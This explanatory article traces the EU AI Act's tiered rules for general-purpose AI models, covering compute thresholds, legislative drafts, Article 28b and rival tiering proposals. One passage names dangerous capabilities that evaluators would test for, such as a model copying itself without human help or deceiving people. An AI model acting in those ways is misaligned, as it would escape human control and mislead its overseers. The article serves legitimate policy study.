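# Tiered governance of general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

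## What the AI Act regulates, and why general-purpose models were hard to fit in

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has been taking effect in stages since February 2025. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services such as a program that scores loan applications. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Every provider of such a model has some fairly light duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have heavier ones as well. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no such tiers. It was written to regulate products, and a general-purpose model is not quite a product, so legislators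 added the tiers during the negotiations, against opposition from some companies and governments.

### A product-safety law

Under EU law on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery, legislators write the requirements, the manufacturer checks its product against them and adds the CE mark before sale, and national authorities inspect products on the market. The preamble to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) ties the rules for high-risk AI to this framework. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) accordingly compares the provider of an AI system to the manufacturer in product-safety law.

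The Act's detailed requirements support the comparison. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, look after the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must then assess the system's conformity, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark, register the system in an EU database and keep the paperwork for ten years. Organisations that only use the system have duties too, but the provider bears most of the burden. Kutterer records that this division was disputed during drafting, since decisions made when a system goes into use can change how it treats people.

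A provider's obligations depend on which of four classes its system falls into. The top class is banned outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, added the ninth prohibition, which covers "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It has applied only since this December.

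The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law. Or it may serve one of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists under eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. A lower tier carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. All other systems are free of obligations under the Act, and when the Commission prepared its proposal, it expected them to make up 85% of all AI systems.

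A system's intended purpose determines its risk class. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The sophistication of the technology hardly matters, so even a crude program that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Tools used in the same field can also be classified differently. In the recruitment examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk, one that only schedules their interviews benefits from an exemption, and one that helps a candidate polish a CV falls outside the high-risk category.

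### One model in two products

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model in a recruitment tool that reads CVs and lists the five best candidates for the recruiter. A games studio uses the same model to write dialogue for its characters. The recruitment tool is plainly high-risk. The game is probably close to unregulated, because the Council of the EU puts video games in the minimal-risk class. However, the National Law Review points out that features that generate content can bring transparency duties.

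The same model can underlie a hiring tool and an entertainment product, but it has no risk class of its own because its developer intended neither use in particular. If the Act classified models by their riskiest possible use, every general-purpose model would be high-risk, and its developer would have to manage the risks of hiring tools, exam graders and credit scorers it had never seen. If the Act instead relied on the developer's stated purpose, a developer could avoid the obligations for hiring tools just by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service.

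The same dilemma still arises in classifying general-purpose systems, such as an all-purpose chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lean towards the stricter answer. A system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the small print does not help a provider whose marketing promotes that use. This is a sensible way to close the loophole, but the guidelines are a draft, would not be binding even when final, and cover finished systems rather than the models they are built on.

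Faults can also be hard to repair. If the recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, its provider is responsible for the fault and can try removing names from the CVs, rewording the instructions to the model, checking the rankings afterwards, or switching to another supplier. But if the bias comes from the data or methods used to train the model, its cause lies in numerical values that the tool's provider did not set. If the provider can access the model only over the internet, it usually cannot inspect or change those values.

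It may not even be able to find the cause. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) compares what a model's developer must disclose to different parties under the final Act. It finds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may request information about design and training that a company building on the model has no right to see. The 2021 proposal entitled such companies to even less information. According to Kutterer, the Commission had in mind mostly narrow models for specific tasks, and assumed that whoever built a high-risk system would obtain the information they needed. Suppliers of ready-trained models only had to cooperate "as appropriate".

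The example supports dividing the duties between the recruitment company and the model's developer, rather than moving them all to the developer. The recruitment company, unlike the developer, knows which jobs its tool is filling and who applies for them. A company that works from a freely downloadable model can also retrain it, at least in part. Dividing the duties requires names for the parties.

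### Who is who in the supply chain

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds the other parts that make it usable, such as a user interface. The boundary is less clear in practice than in the preamble. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) observed that there was no common way to draw it. For their own purposes, they counted the source code and the "weights" (the numerical values a model learns in training, also called parameters) as the model, and everything else as the system.

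A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. Before 2024, most people in the debate used "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on such a model and itself serves many purposes. An all-purpose chatbot qualifies, but a recruitment tool built on such a model does not, because it does a single job.

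The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The recruitment tool has two providers behind it, the developer of the model and the company that built the tool, though one company can be both. The Act also calls the company that built the tool a downstream provider. The employer that uses the tool to fill a vacancy is its deployer. A downstream modifier, a term from the European Commission's guidance and not the Act's definitions, is someone who changes another provider's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the change is significant.

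These labels depend on what an organisation does, so they can change. An employer that buys licences to an existing model for its staff does not become the model's provider. But under Article 25 of the Act, a company that repurposes a general chatbot that was not high-risk to rank applicants can acquire all the obligations of a provider of a high-risk system.

### Measuring a model by its training

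If legislators cannot sort general-purpose models by intended use, they have to sort them by some property of the models themselves. The Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Capabilities are hard to measure, especially before a model exists. The legislators therefore used training compute as a proxy, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

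Heim and Koessler favour this measure as a first filter, since it tends to rise with capability, costs little to calculate and is available before training begins. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. For the ordinary kind of language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a simple estimate is good enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

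Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should then change takes roughly twice as many, or four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

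6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times 10^25 FLOP, the figure above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the speed of the processors by their number and by the time they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B in a week would take about 200,000 A100s. In practice it would take more, because processors in a large training run fall well short of their rated speed. The Commission's guidance lets providers use either method.

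The formula covers only the main training run. The Act's preamble also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024 this made little difference to the total. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

The threshold of 10^25 is a total number of operations, but it is easily mistaken for a number of operations per second. People write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate. Kutterer correctly reports the threshold as a cumulative amount, but explains FLOPs in a footnote as a measure of processing speed. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need about 32 billion A100s running at once to reach it, and the upper tier would be empty. Limits on speed do exist elsewhere, which adds to the confusion.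 The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, had one for computing clusters as well as a limit on total training compute.

### How the EU makes a law

Three institutions produced the Act. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes legislation. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national government ministers, then amend the proposal. According to the European Parliament, the two have equal rights in this procedure, and a proposal becomes law only if both approve an identical text.

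The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates among member states every six months. The presidency plans the Council's work and speaks for it in dealings with the Parliament, a role the current Irish presidency describes as that of an "honest broker". Several presidencies handled the AI Act, including the Slovenian, French, Czech and Spanish, so the Council's chief negotiator changed repeatedly while the technology was also changing.

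The formal procedure allows up to three readings. In practice, the institutions do much of the bargaining in trilogues, which are closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission that can take place at any stage. The Treaties do not mention trilogues, which began as a very informal habit in the early 1990s, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021). Parliament's side consists of the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the file) and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups, according to The Parliament Magazine. The presidency represents the Council, and the Commission acts as a kind of mediator.

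Outsiders see little of a trilogue. A month after the political agreement of 8 December 2023, there was no public text, and Kutterer had to base her analysis on a leaked compromise proposal. A trilogue deal is also provisional until Parliament and the Council formally approve it, which gives a government that dislikes the result another chance to resist.

The negotiators had to decide which general-purpose models would have no special duties, which would have light ones and which would have heavy ones. They also had to divide responsibilities at each level among the model's provider, anyone who modifies the model, the company that builds the product, and the authorities that supervise them. They settled these questions in stages, some of them after the Act was in force.

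## From no rules to rules for every foundation model, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have required very little of a company that trained a general-purpose model and sold access to it. The request to cooperate "as appropriate" was in Recital 60, which applied equally to suppliers of software tools, data and network services. A recital is a paragraph of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. Kutterer finds nothing else in the proposal aimed at model providers. In the recruitment example, the company behind the hiring tool would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, with whatever help the model's developer chose to give.

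Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, uses a telecoms comparison to explain the disagreement that followed. Some people wanted to regulate only the products that reach the market. Others wanted to regulate the whole production chain, including foundation models, which resemble the wholesale services that telecoms companies sell to one another. The Council stayed fairly close to the first view, while Parliament eventually adopted the second.

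### The Council's drafts

Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021 and, according to Kutterer, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In the recruitment example, the developer would have had no duties, and the recruitment company would have had all of them.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and changed course. On 13 May it circulated an amendment on "general-purpose AI systems", according to *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024). The amendment gave these systems their own title in the Act. Providers would take on some of the high-risk obligations if their systems served high-risk uses. The developer would now have had duties because of the hiring tool but not the video game.

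The Czech presidency kept this idea and got the governments to agree. On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted its negotiating position, called the general approach, which extended certain high-risk requirements to providers of general-purpose AI. It left the details to an implementing act, a later Commission decision on how to apply a law. Kutterer sees this as a way to avoid a clash between member states, whose views were moving further apart.

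There was also a practical argument for postponement, since the technology was changing quickly and the Commission can revise an implementing act more easily than legislators can amend a law. But the governments had postponed the main question of what a developer would have to do. Brakel and Uuk (2023) objected in *FLI Position Paper* that the rules would then take even longer to arrive than the two years the law already allowed for preparation. They were writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

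The Council's text also had a loophole. Its duties depended on high-risk use, so a provider could avoid them by prohibiting such uses in its usage policy, and keep selling the same model. A recruitment company would then have had to find another supplier, who might well have had the same terms, or ignore the policy, which would have broken its contract and made it responsible for a high-risk system with no claim on the developer for help.

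Such a clause can be legitimate. In product-safety law, a manufacturer normally decides what its product is for, and a developer may have good reasons to keep an unreliable model away from hiring decisions. But the clause is easy to write, and the Council's text gave developers a strong reason to write it. Brakel and Uuk wanted to close the loophole and make providers enforce their own terms through "know your customer" checks. A provider would ask its business customers how they intended to use the model, check again at intervals, and restrict access if the answers proved false. They report that Microsoft had proposed a version of this for sensitive uses and that OpenAI favoured such measures. These checks suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a developer that has released the weights for download can no longer withdraw access.

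### ChatGPT and the debate in Parliament

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. By January ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Kutterer notes that no consumer software had ever grown so fast. Parliament had not yet finished its own text, so its members could still respond to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT made the existing categories look inadequate. The 2021 proposal assumed that a system provider would stand between the model and the public and be responsible for the particular use. But millions of people were using ChatGPT, the developer's own product, for purposes they chose themselves. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023), written that spring, describes the resulting dilemma. Classing large language models as high-risk because they are general could hold back AI development in the EU. Classing them as chatbots would only require telling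 people that they are dealing with a machine, which would not help them tell true answers from invented ones.

*A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI website, criticises the fixed list of high-risk uses for similar reasons, calling it "too static for AI made in 2023". The members of Parliament who drafted the new rules justified them more simply, citing the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*).

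An early version, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) of 14 April, still relied partly on contracts. The Commission would draft voluntary model terms for agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, including suppliers of foundation models. By May the drafters had added direct duties. Two committees approved the package on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's own summary.

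### What Article 28b required

Parliament took the term "foundation model" from computer science, where researchers at Stanford had coined it in 2021. Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (Hacker, 2023), written for a hearing in the German parliament, explains that a program that can only tell people from dogs in pictures is not a foundation model, but GPT-4 is, because it can summarise, complete and write text.

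Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained that the draft's definition of a foundation model also covered narrow models, such as those for weather or content moderation. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, it asked for firmer criteria for capability and versatility. Brakel and Uuk worried instead that a developer might escape the definition by training a general model in simulated environments, without "broad data at scale".

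They also feared that providers would withhold their models from other businesses to avoid counting as foundation model providers, and they classified Anthropic's Claude as outside the category because Anthropic sold it only as a stand-alone product. This seems to be a misreading, because the definition depended on whether a model *could* be adapted, and Article 28b expressly covered stand-alone models.

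The article applied before release, whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained;
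- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included examining the sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, as well as "corrigibility" (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), and test for them during development;
- use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste, and make the model's consumption measurable;
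- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies building on the model;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in the EU database that the Act was creating for high-risk systems.

Some of these duties were weaker than they look. The energy duty would not begin until the relevant standards existed, and providers could experiment with their quality management. Hacker reads the text as requiring independent experts to verify the tests, but the text mentions such experts only as an example of an appropriate method. The registration duty was firmer and would have given the authorities a list of the foundation models on the market, including those not used in any high-risk product. Providers would also have had to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

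The documentation was also meant for downstream companies. If a high-risk system directly incorporated a foundation model, another provision required the model's provider to supply the information, technical access or other help that the system's provider needed to comply. The 2021 proposal gave the recruitment company no right to such help. Microsoft (2023) accepted the principle in its recommendations for the trilogues, but asked for "appropriate" rather than "extensive" documentation. The change could matter considerably in a dispute over how much a developer must reveal about its training data.

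Further duties applied to providers of foundation models used in systems intended to generate content such as text, images, audio or video, and to anyone who specialised a foundation model into such a system. Both had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, train the model with adequate safeguards against generating illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

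The copyright duty raised a practical problem because, as Hacker points out, even experts often disagree about whether a work is protected. A developer that had processed 20 million images might therefore have to make 20 million legal judgements. He suggests letting developers list everything that may be protected, even if some of it is not, and leaving authors to assert their rights.

The extra duties depended on a model's type of output, so they did not create a heavier tier for more dangerous models. According to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), they would probably have applied to most foundation models in practice. Its example is CLIP, which relates images to text. CLIP generates nothing itself, but developers often build it into image generators such as DALL-E.

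Article 28b did not otherwise distinguish between foundation models. It set no threshold for training compute, users or revenue, and gave no number for "at scale". Parliament put some softer provisions elsewhere, including plans for an independent AI Office and general principles that all providers should make their best efforts to follow. It also placed the rules for foundation models under the title on high-risk systems, which in Kutterer's view led to inconsistencies, since the duties no longer depended on high-risk use.

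### The layers proposed by Hacker, Engel and Mauer

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) had already proposed a different way to divide the duties. Their paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, went through several versions in early 2023. It distinguished between the developer of a model, the deployer who adapts it for a particular use, the people who use the result, and the recipients who see the output. (Their deployer is closer to the Act's downstream provider than to its deployer.) The paper proposed three layers of obligations.

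The bottom layer sets minimum standards for every large generative model and covers problems that a developer can best solve at the source. Existing law on data protection, discrimination and product liability already applies at this level. The proposal adds selected duties on training data, cybersecurity, transparency, sustainability and the moderation of harmful content. A developer would report, for instance, where its training data came from, how well the model performed, and what it had done about harmful output.

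The middle layer contains the Act's full high-risk rules, including formal risk management, and applies only if someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. They compare this to the rules for screws. A screw for a spacecraft has to meet strict aerospace standards, which would make no sense for screws in a DIY shop. In the recruitment example, the hiring tool would trigger the middle layer, but the video game would not.

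The top layer, on cooperation, would give the recruitment company rights to information and access from the developer, to make compliance with the other two layers possible.

Hacker finds the same three layers in Parliament's text and approves of much of it, including the data duties. He mainly objects to the risk assessment in the bottom layer, which he calls "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se". A developer would have to study hypothetical harms from uses that might never occur, although the company choosing a use could assess its harms concretely.

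"Tantamount" is a little strong, because Article 28b omitted some of a high-risk provider's duties, such as affixing a CE mark. The objection is reasonable for uses like hiring, where the harm depends heavily on the product and a company is responsible for examining it, but it is weaker for misuse. Brakel and Uuk warn that general-purpose systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. No company will register a product for designing weapons and assess its risks, so if the developer does not look for this danger before release, probably nobody with duties under the Act will. Content moderation would catch some misuse, but often only after a user or volunteer tester had reported it.

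### The same duties for large and small developers

Brakel and Uuk supported Parliament's decision to place most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI, "because they have the necessary financial resources and knowledge to comply". OpenAI and Google had both, but a start-up or university group whose model met the same definition had far less of either, so the rule was hard to justify for them on that basis.

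Compliance would have cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that documentation, testing and a quality management system cost a developer $1 million. *A law for foundation models* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million, so compliance would add less than 1% to OpenAI's bill. If a start-up had spent $1 million on training, its bill would double. A more capable model would cost more to test, but much of the paperwork costs about the same for any model. Hacker and his co-authors feared that such rules would produce a "winner-takes-all scenario", concentrating the market even further in a few large companies.

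Parliament tried to protect small businesses, but mainly as customers. Under Article 28a, a supplier could not enforce unfair terms that it had imposed on a small company or start-up buying components for a high-risk system. Article 28b had no exemption for small companies that built foundation models themselves. Parliament's exemption for open-source components did not help them either, because Article 28b expressly applied to open-source foundation models. Stability AI warned that careless regulation of model development could stifle "collaborative research and grassroots innovation".

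A small developer could have argued that the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the article, allowed it to do less. Once official technical standards existed, it could also have followed them and been presumed to comply. Until then, it would have needed lawyers to interpret "appropriate", another expense that a large company can more easily afford.

The better argument for uniform duties is that a model's faults do not depend on the size of its developer. Biased training data can bias a hiring tool whether the model came from Google or a five-person startup in Tallinn, and the recruitment company needs the documentation in either case. Kutterer notes that researchers had already identified in smaller models most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, which included bias, invented answers and disinformation. Rules that exempted every model below the frontier would therefore have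 missed many known problems.

This argument supports common duties on data and documentation. It is a much weaker reason to make every developer broadly assess risks to democracy and the rule of law, especially a developer whose model has a few hundred users. Hacker and his co-authors did not propose a separate class for the largest models either. Their minimum standards would have applied to large and small developers alike, and they kept those standards lighter by moving formal risk management to the middle layer. The one duty they tied to size was a suggested comprehensive audit for models with particularly many users, an idea they borrowed from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

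## Rival designs for tiers in 2023

Parliament's text of June 2023 placed the same duties on every developer of a foundation model. By the autumn, negotiators were considering heavier duties for some models than for others. In October the Spanish presidency of the Council circulated a plan that sorted models by training compute and systems by their number of users. Researchers, campaigners and companies proposed other designs, some in reply to the Spanish plan. They disagreed mainly about the criteria for placing a model in the heavier tier, and a few wanted no such tier.

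In *Drawing Lines* (November 2023), Bommasani distinguishes four things on which a government can base a tier: the developer, the resources that went into the model, the model's performance in evaluations, and its impact on society. Bommasani works at Stanford University, where he had co-led the report that introduced the term "foundation model".

Bommasani rejects the developer's size as a basis for tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups, and their headcount was a poor measure of their models' influence. Many large companies build models for their own narrow purposes and would face needlessly heavy duties under such a rule. The other three bases all had serious supporters, and a group of European companies proposed one he does not list, the model's openness.

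### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The earliest of these designs was The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), published on 27 September. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance and campaigned for binding rules. It complained that most definitions confused models with the generative products built on them, and it kept the two apart in its three tiers:

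- generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers and the fewest duties;
- "Type-I" GPAI models, with about 14 providers and more duties;
- "Type-II" GPAI models, the cutting edge, with about 10 providers and the full list of duties.

Each tier's duties include those of the tier below. Six companies made models in both of the upper tiers, so those tiers had about 18 different providers in total. A games studio that generates dialogue with somebody else's model would be in the bottom tier, however powerful the model is. Parliament had done almost the reverse by adding duties for generative AI.

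The Future Society separated tiers by the generality of a model's capabilities, which in its view "predicts quite well" how risky the model is. Generality had no accepted measure, so The Future Society proposed using training compute until a better one was available. Developers know how much compute they use and can predict it, because it is one of their main costs. Researchers kept looking for a direct measure after the Act became law. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, proposes combining test scores from several cognitive domains into a single number.

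*AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023) proposed one special class of "frontier models", defined partly by compute. The class would start at 10^24 FLOP, and Bas counted seven existing models above that threshold. He was writing for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), an organisation that works to reduce risks from advanced AI.

Under Bas's plan, independent experts would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help or deceiving people, and for any tendency to cause extreme harm. The developer would have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If it offered the model as an online service, it would also have to control access, keep logs, watch for misuse and plan for serious incidents. Bas argued that a class with only a handful of providers could justify stricter obligations than a broad one, and would spare smaller developers.

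The numbers in these proposals were rough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a memo from December 2023, counted ten models from six companies above 10^24 FLOP, and only two models above 10^25. New releases may explain some of the difference from Bas's seven. But most companies did not disclose their compute, as Bommasani points out, so the counts relied on estimates. The memo's count of six companies also differs from the September blueprint's ten or so Type-II providers, which suggests that the choice of threshold and data mattered a good deal. The thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000.

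Bommasani's main objection to compute is that it measures what went into a model, not what comes out. More compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting the next word, the task it is trained on. But nobody had shown that compute also predicts the results of risk evaluations, let alone a model's effects on society, which depend heavily on how the developer distributes the model. Developers can also greatly change a model's behaviour with techniques that need little compute, such as further training on human feedback.

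He adds that a single threshold makes little sense for different kinds of model. Image generators take much less compute than leading language models. A threshold high enough to pick out GPT-4 would miss Stable Diffusion, despite direct evidence that it had contributed to AI-generated pornography. Lowering the threshold to include Stable Diffusion would also bring in many language models.

Google made a similar case in a lobbying paper of October 2023, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It had an obvious interest, since it was one of the six companies above 10^24 FLOP. Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training method and data stayed the same. In practice, developers kept improving all three. Google also argued that two models trained with equal compute are not equally safe if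 one developer checks its data for bias and tests its model continuously while the other does neither.

The point about changing methods is good, but the comparison of two developers is much less persuasive. A tier determines who must take precautions. If both models are in the upper tier, the careless developer must do what the careful one already does, which is the purpose of the rule. It would be odd to exempt a developer from safety duties because it had already carried them out.

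Supporters of compute thresholds answered the remaining objections by treating compute as a starting point. Bas acknowledged that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, carry significant risks with little compute, and that thresholds would need other benchmarks beside them. He expected the threshold to fall as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and to rise as regulators understood existing models better and could worry less about those well behind the frontier. He also cited an estimate that the cost of compute halves about every 30 months. At that rate, a given training run becomes ten times cheaper in a little over eight years, so a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will eventually cover much smaller firms unless somebody raises it. In a later working document quoted by Pinsent Masons, the AI Office itself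 still called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

### What the duties would cost

Many companies objected to any heavier tier because of the expense. In a December memo replying to them, The Future Society compared the estimated cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text under negotiation, with the investment needed to build a model. Compliance came to 1.34% of the total for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.22% for GPT-4, and 0.07% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which nobody had yet built.

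For the 10^24 model, the memo put the cost of internal testing at about €362,500, which would cover five extra employees on San Francisco salaries for three months. An outside evaluation would cost about €101,000, and documentation and quality management another €360,000. For larger models, the memo assumed that internal tests would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute and that the outside evaluation would also cost more.

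The percentages depend heavily on what the memo counts as investment. It includes the purchase of chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model, and a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff, about €41 million regardless of the model's size. That payroll makes up two thirds of the €61 million that the memo gives for a model at 10^24 FLOP. Without the payroll, compliance would still come to only about 4% of the remaining investment. The conclusion that large developers could afford the duties therefore seems sound, although the percentage would be higher for a firm that rents its chips.

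The memo has no estimate for models below 10^24 FLOP, where the complaint about costs was strongest. Its figures help explain that complaint, because total compliance costs rise only from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million while compute grows a hundredfold. The Future Society used its estimate to call for stricter duties on models of 10^24 FLOP, but the same figures are also a good reason for lighter duties on small models.

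### Demonstrated impact

Bommasani prefers to assign models to tiers by impact. He argues that because the AI Act grew out of product-safety law, the models with the greatest demonstrated effects on the public should get the most scrutiny. He follows the example of the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly active users in the EU.

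A foundation model's users are harder to count, because most people reach it through another company's product. Bommasani suggests counting either the applications that depend on a model or the people who use those applications. Neither is ideal. Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both had products that relied on GPT-4, and someone practising Spanish would count as much as someone using the bank's tool, where a mistake could matter far more. Also, nobody was tracking which products used which models.

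Bommasani found a partial solution in Parliament's text, which would have required providers to register both foundation models and high-risk systems in a public database. He wanted to add one line to the form, where the provider of a high-risk system would name any foundation models it depends on. The recruitment company would then declare the model behind its hiring tool, and the authorities could see how many hiring tools, exam graders and credit scorers depended on the same model. This would also work for freely downloadable models, whose developers often do not know who uses them. The games studio would have nothing to declare, because its game is not high-risk.

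On 1 December, Bommasani and four Stanford colleagues, including the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, turned the idea into a two-tier proposal for the negotiators. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published it as a compromise between the EU institutions' positions rather than its authors' ideal law.

The generic tier would cover commercial providers and other well-funded developers, but exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. Covered providers would register their models and publish a transparency report. The report would describe, among other things, the training data, the compute and energy used, and the model's capabilities, limitations, benchmark results and foreseeable risks. A provider that left a risk unmitigated would have to explain why.

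The high-impact tier adds duties that go beyond disclosure. Providers would have to:

- publish their rules for the model's behaviour, their risk-management policies and the results of risk evaluations in categories chosen by the AI Office;
- examine their data sources for suitability and bias;
- follow standards on energy efficiency;
- protect the model's weights against theft;
- attack their own model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, and report the results to the AI Office;
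- give approved independent auditors access to the model;
- train the model with safeguards against generating illegal content;
- report harmful incidents to a central government platform.

The Stanford group also rated the burden of the generic tier, without putting a monetary figure on it. It rated 13 of the 16 items in the transparency report as "minimal cost", since developers already had the information or needed it for their own business. It expected "some cost" for describing the data sources, summarising the data, and reporting risks and mitigations. These judgements are informal, but they put pressure on companies to say which particular duty is too expensive.

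The group's cost estimates are weak because they leave out legal fees, although the group noted that disclosing data sources might require legal review because it could expose a developer to liability. For a company worried about copyright claims, lawsuits would cost far more than the paperwork. The group did not estimate costs for the high-impact tier, but it expected the burden to be small compared with the cost of building such models.

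Unlike the companies in the debate, the Stanford group was not selling a model, but it had a professional stake in transparency. Several of the proposed disclosures came from its own Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they reveal.

The proposal did not set a number for the upper tier. It left the threshold to the AI Office, which could consult outside experts and change it quickly. The authors were wary of handing the job to standards bodies, where a small group of companies might dominate. They listed seven possible measures of impact:

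- paying customers;
- downstream applications;
- downstream high-risk systems;
- users across all downstream systems;
- users across high-risk systems;
- the number of Annex III areas in which those high-risk systems operate;
- queries sent to the model.

A provider knows how many customers it has, and the linked register would supply the three figures on high-risk systems. For the other figures, the authorities would need distributors to cooperate or would have to monitor the market themselves.

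Nobody can observe a model's impact until people have been using it, and by then the developer has made most of the decisions that a regulator might want to influence. Bommasani concedes this problem, and ChatGPT's rapid growth suggests that even a quick regulator could have been late. The developer also cannot know in advance which duties it will have, so Bommasani proposes a grace period between classification and compliance. The generic tier would at least ensure some information from the start.

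Google objected that the number of users is a poor measure of risk. A few people in critical sectors could do great harm with a bad tool, while millions might use another for trivial tasks. The Stanford measures partly address this objection because they include the number of high-risk systems and the areas they cover, but they do not help with deliberate misuse. Google observed that people with bad intentions will look for a suitable model whether or not it is popular, and a register of hiring tools and exam graders would not reveal that a model was unusually good at helping someone make a weapon.

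### Capability tests

Google preferred to have no special tier. It wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice that the Commission would write with companies and experts. If the legislators insisted on a tier, Google wanted it to depend on how models performed in tests. It compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the details of its production.

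Tests have an advantage over compute and user numbers because they assess the model itself. They can reveal surprising abilities in a small model and reflect safeguards that the developer has added. They can also be run before release, though usually only after the expensive part of training. Bas also wanted tests during training, so that a developer could stop if a dangerous capability appeared.

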